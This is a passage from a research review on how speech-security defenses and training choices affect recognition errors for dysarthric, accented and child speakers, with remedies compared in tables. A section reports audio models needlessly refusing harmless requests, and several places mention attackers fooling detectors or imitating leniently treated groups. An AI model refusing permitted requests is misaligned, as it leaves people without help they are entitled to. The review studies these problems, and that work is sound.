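If purification adds 2 points to the error rate for typical speakers and 6 for atypical ones, purifying only the recordings that a detector flags would reduce both increases. Yadav and colleagues found that one synthetic-speech detector had false alarm rates of 2.3% for American women and 27.5% for South Asian women. If those rates held for typical and atypical speakers respectively, the average increase would fall from 2 points to about 0.05 for typical speakers and from 6 to 1.65 for atypical speakers. The gap between the groups would shrink from 4 points to 1.6, although the increase for atypical speakers would be about 36 times that for typical speakers instead of three times. The real increases could be larger if the detector tends to flag the recordings that the purifier damages most.

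The system also loses some protection, because attacks that the detector misses reach the recognizer unpurified. A careful attacker would try to fool the detector too. The developer has to build the detector, for which Li and colleagues used 256,000 altered recordings, but saves computing time whenever the purifier doesn't run.

Deciding when to intervene can be difficult. Selective denoising based on intelligibility narrowed gender gaps but usually raised the average error rate. Moure and colleagues had more success when they gave fine-tuned models clinical details about a dysarthric speaker only for recordings that were hard to transcribe. WER fell by about a tenth, from 6.65% to 5.99% for one model. But they identified the hard recordings by checking transcripts against the correct text, which a system in actual use doesn't have. None of the other ways of identifying them that they tried,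 such as disagreement between systems, gave the same gain.

### Training on accented and child speech

Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, trained recognizers further on English conversations from 26 accent groups. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average loss over all recordings, $L_{\text{avg}}$, so it can neglect small groups. They added the loss of the worst-served group and two minor terms:

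$$L = L_{\text{avg}} + \max_g L_g + 0.06\,L_{\text{SD}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{IRM}}$$

The minor terms discourage overconfidence and reliance on cues that hold only in some settings.

Adding the missing speech seems to matter more than the fairness mix's special objective, since ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning cut Whisper large's average WER from 58.3% to 26.7%, and the mix cut it to 24.1%. The gap between the best and worst accents fell from 114 points to 30.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and 30.8 with the mix. Across the seven models tested, the mix always gave the lower average WER but left a wider gap in four. The mix also failed to help Urdu and Indian accents with SeamlessM4T, a model from Meta.

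Small amounts of child speech help too. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech*, 165 minutes of carefully labeled recordings cut the share of speech sounds that a model missed from 17.7% to 8.6%. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) changed how Whisper represents sound before recognition. The new version had a WER of 11.1% on children's speech, compared with 13.2% for a Whisper model fine-tuned in the same way, although it dropped slightly more words. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) cites a less resource-intensive method for Dutch, a prompt made of phrases from children's speech, which also reduced errors.

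The computing is affordable. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026), fine-tuning a medium-sized Whisper model on Dutch children's speech took about 28 hours on one graphics card. Collecting the recordings is harder. *Can You Hear Me Now?*, by Shrivastava, Speights and Pathak, describes it as costly and ethically complex, especially for children with speech disorders.

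Their own method trains Whisper to hide information about the speaker. A second network predicts traits such as age or accent from Whisper's internal features, and the training penalizes Whisper when the prediction is correct. Their account gives no error rates. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* tested the same technique on synthetic-speech detectors. It lowered one detector's equal error rates by about 2 points without narrowing the gender gap in false rejections, and raised another's by about 6 points. Hiding accents could also make a speech recognizer less accurate, since Parekh suggested that the features that distinguish accents also help to distinguish speech sounds.

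### Training on dysarthric speech

The largest gains for dysarthric speakers come from the Speech Accessibility Project, which collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's Parakeet on about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 of these speakers. Their best entry in the project's 2026 challenge had a character error rate of 7.8%, compared with 15.3% for the official baseline.

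They also tested a fine-tuned model on 124 people who weren't in its training data, grouped by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. The table gives character error rates for sentences that weren't in the training data either.

| Whisper's error rate | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
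| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people with the most errors gained the most by either measure, though almost a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong. A test that reuses training sentences would make the remedy look better than it is, because the same model's error rate on new speakers was 2.6% for sentences it had seen in training and 6.4% for unfamiliar ones. Nguyen and colleagues also tried several other changes that made no difference on average but made recognition worse for slow or severely affected speakers.

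Moure and colleagues got a similar result with another model, Voxtral-Small. Fine-tuning it on the project's recordings cut its WER from 13.9% to 6.7% for speakers who were not in the training data. The volunteers' recording work benefits people who never made a recording.

### Personal models

A personal model can do much better for someone with severe dysarthria, but that person usually has to supply the recordings. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, fine-tuned Whisper for one German speaker, who read fairy tales aloud for 92 hours. The speaker later used the model in a phone app and corrected its mistakes. These corrections gave the researchers a second test set, from everyday life. The table shows WER on both test sets.

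| Recordings used for training | Fairy tales | Everyday speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |

With all the fairy-tale recordings, WER on everyday speech fell to 7.8%. The first hour or so was enough for reading aloud, but the next 21 hours lowered WER on everyday speech by another 22 points. The speaker said that recording took a lot of effort and long breaks, and would have been impossible anywhere but at home.

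Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, needed much less. Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, recorded 765 samples of his own Portuguese, totaling 3 hours and 22 minutes. Fine-tuning reduced Whisper large-v3's WER on his speech from 30.4% to 12.4%. He ran everything on his own computer to keep the recordings private, so he paid for the hardware and did the technical work himself.

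People with milder cases may need to record only a few minutes of speech. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) cites a study in which most participants got usable accuracy from three or four minutes of recordings. Moure and colleagues cite a Google-based system that reached a word error rate of about 5% using a few examples from the same speaker, without retraining. If that also works for severe dysarthria, it could remove most of the recording burden.

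### Does the gain survive a defense?

None of these studies includes a security defense, so the gains could shrink once a developer adds one. In de Groot and colleagues' tests on dysarthric speech, the best evidence on this question, fine-tuning Whisper on enhanced recordings removed almost all the harm done by a diffusion enhancer. The gains will therefore probably survive purification if the developer trains the recognizer on purified speech.

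A model trained on untreated audio is more vulnerable to noise. Condado and Lobo trained theirs on raw recordings from a quiet office and found that it did noticeably worse in noisy places. A defense that injects noise could easily have a similar effect. The developer would then have to retrain each personal model whenever the defense changed. The speaker wouldn't have to record again if the original recordings still existed, but someone would have to store that sensitive data.

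If a separate filter rejects a quarter of someone's commands before they reach the recognizer, at most 75% can succeed on the first try, however good the personalized recognizer is, so filters need training on atypical speech too.

### Separate thresholds

Giving each group its own threshold can make false rejection rates more equal without retraining the filter. In *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, separate thresholds for women and men cut the gap in false rejections from 7.8 to 3.6 percentage points for one detector and from 5.4 to 1.4 for another, with almost no change in equal error rates. However, the paper elsewhere gives the first detector's original gap as 5.0 points, which would make its improvement much smaller.

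*What You Train Is What You Get* shows that such a correction can make speakers easier to impersonate. Some of its detectors were trained on all the available recordings of women but only a quarter of those of men. Equalizing false rejections cut the rate for men from 3.7% to 1.2%, but the detectors then caught 85% of fake male voices, down from 97%.

More balanced training data helped without that drawback. Raising the share of men's recordings from a quarter to three quarters narrowed the gap in equal error rates from 1.9 to 0.4 points, but the gap stayed at about 1.6 points on attacks missing from the training data. Thresholds set for one attack also raised false rejections above 70% when applied to others, so an operator would have to keep resetting them as attackers changed their methods.

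Separate thresholds also require the system to know or guess the speaker's group. The benchmark's labels include gender, but a voice assistant would have to ask about dysarthria or infer it from the sound, and it could guess wrong. Moure and colleagues argue that clinical information should be optional and under the user's control.

An attacker could also imitate a group that gets a more lenient threshold. In the earlier example with normally distributed suspicion scores, a system that rejects 1% of each group's genuine speech needs a threshold of 2.33 for typical speakers and 2.83 for atypical ones. It then catches 75% of the attacks it classes as typical speech but only 57% of those it classes as atypical.

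A personal threshold would avoid group labels. The system could learn how one person's genuine recordings usually score and react only when a recording is unusual for that person. This would suit a phone or a bank account better than a shared warehouse robot, because the system has to know whose threshold to use before it judges the voice. No published study seems to have tested the idea on atypical speakers.

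### Fewer needless refusals

Asking a model to consider the context can prevent many needless refusals. Yang and colleagues prompted models to analyze the background and the request, then infer what the speaker wanted. On their requests with explanatory background sounds, refusals fell from 43% to 18% for GPT-Audio, from 31% to 5% for Gemini 3, and from 43% to 21% for MiMo-V2-Omni.

They don't report whether the models still refused harmful requests. An attacker might be able to exploit the same reasoning, for example by playing a siren while asking how to break into a car. The provider pays for the extra computing, and the user may wait longer for an answer.

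Steering had a clearer disadvantage. Yang and colleagues subtracted a direction linked to refusal from the internal activity of three open models. The models then refused fewer harmless requests but also fewer harmful ones, and their combined score on the two got worse.

Developers can help some dysarthric speakers by leaving out the clinical details that made Gemma-4-12B refuse so many of their recordings. This has little downside for models that weren't trained with those details, because the details gave them no real help.

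### Another way to make the request

A fallback channel keeps the security check but gives the speaker another way past it. Typing is the cheapest fallback for the company, but it can be slow for the people who need it most. Condado types slowly because cerebral palsy affects his hands. He can prepare a talk and have software read it aloud, but he rarely uses the software in conversation because most people don't wait for him to finish typing.

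Confirming a command can take much less time than repeating it. The warehouse worker in the earlier example lost 13.5 minutes per shift to repeating rejected commands. If the robot displayed the command it had recognized and he could approve it with a two-second button press instead of a ten-second repeat, he would lose 2.7 minutes. A spoken "yes" would be less secure than a button press, because an attacker who can play a command can also play a "yes".

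Confirmation also exposes silent errors. Condado's app reads the recognized text aloud after about two seconds, so he can repeat himself if it is wrong. Huber and colleagues' app shows the text and lets the speaker correct it. Those corrections supplied another 8.8 hours of training data, so the time spent on them also improved the model.

A human can handle cases that no software can, but the operator pays for the staff. If a bank's detector flags a quarter of 1,000 genuine callers and each manual check takes five minutes, the bank needs about 21 hours of staff time. This expense gives the bank a reason to fix the detector, but only if it hires enough staff instead of leaving callers waiting.

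### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cost on harmless speech | Protection | Who pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purify only suspicious audio | Lower, but less so for groups with many false alarms | Lower if the detector misses attacks | Developer | Weak: no false alarm rates |
| Train on atypical speech | Fewer errors, especially in severe cases | Unknown | Developer and volunteers who record | Strong, but almost none with a defense |
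| Personal model | Far fewer errors | Unknown | Mostly the speaker | Good for a few people, without a defense |
| Separate thresholds | More equal rejections | Can fall for the group treated leniently | Operator; speakers may have to disclose their group | Moderate for gender, none for speech disorders |
| Reasoning about context | Fewer needless refusals | Unknown | Provider, and users who wait longer | One benchmark, three models |
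| Steering away from refusal | Fewer needless refusals | Lower | Provider | One benchmark, three models |
| Typing, a button or a human | Rejections remain but do less harm | Kept if the channel is secure | Speaker's time or operator's staff | Mostly personal accounts |

A developer should probably start by training the recognizer and any filter on atypical speech with the defense switched on, because this needs no group labels after deployment and requires nothing extra from most speakers. Until that works well enough, a button or a human can limit the harm. Separate thresholds for each group are harder to justify where an attacker can choose which group to imitate.

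Some people will still need a personal model. If a company's defense makes one necessary, the company could pay them for the hours they spend recording and, with their permission, keep the recordings so that they don't have to record again when the defense changes.
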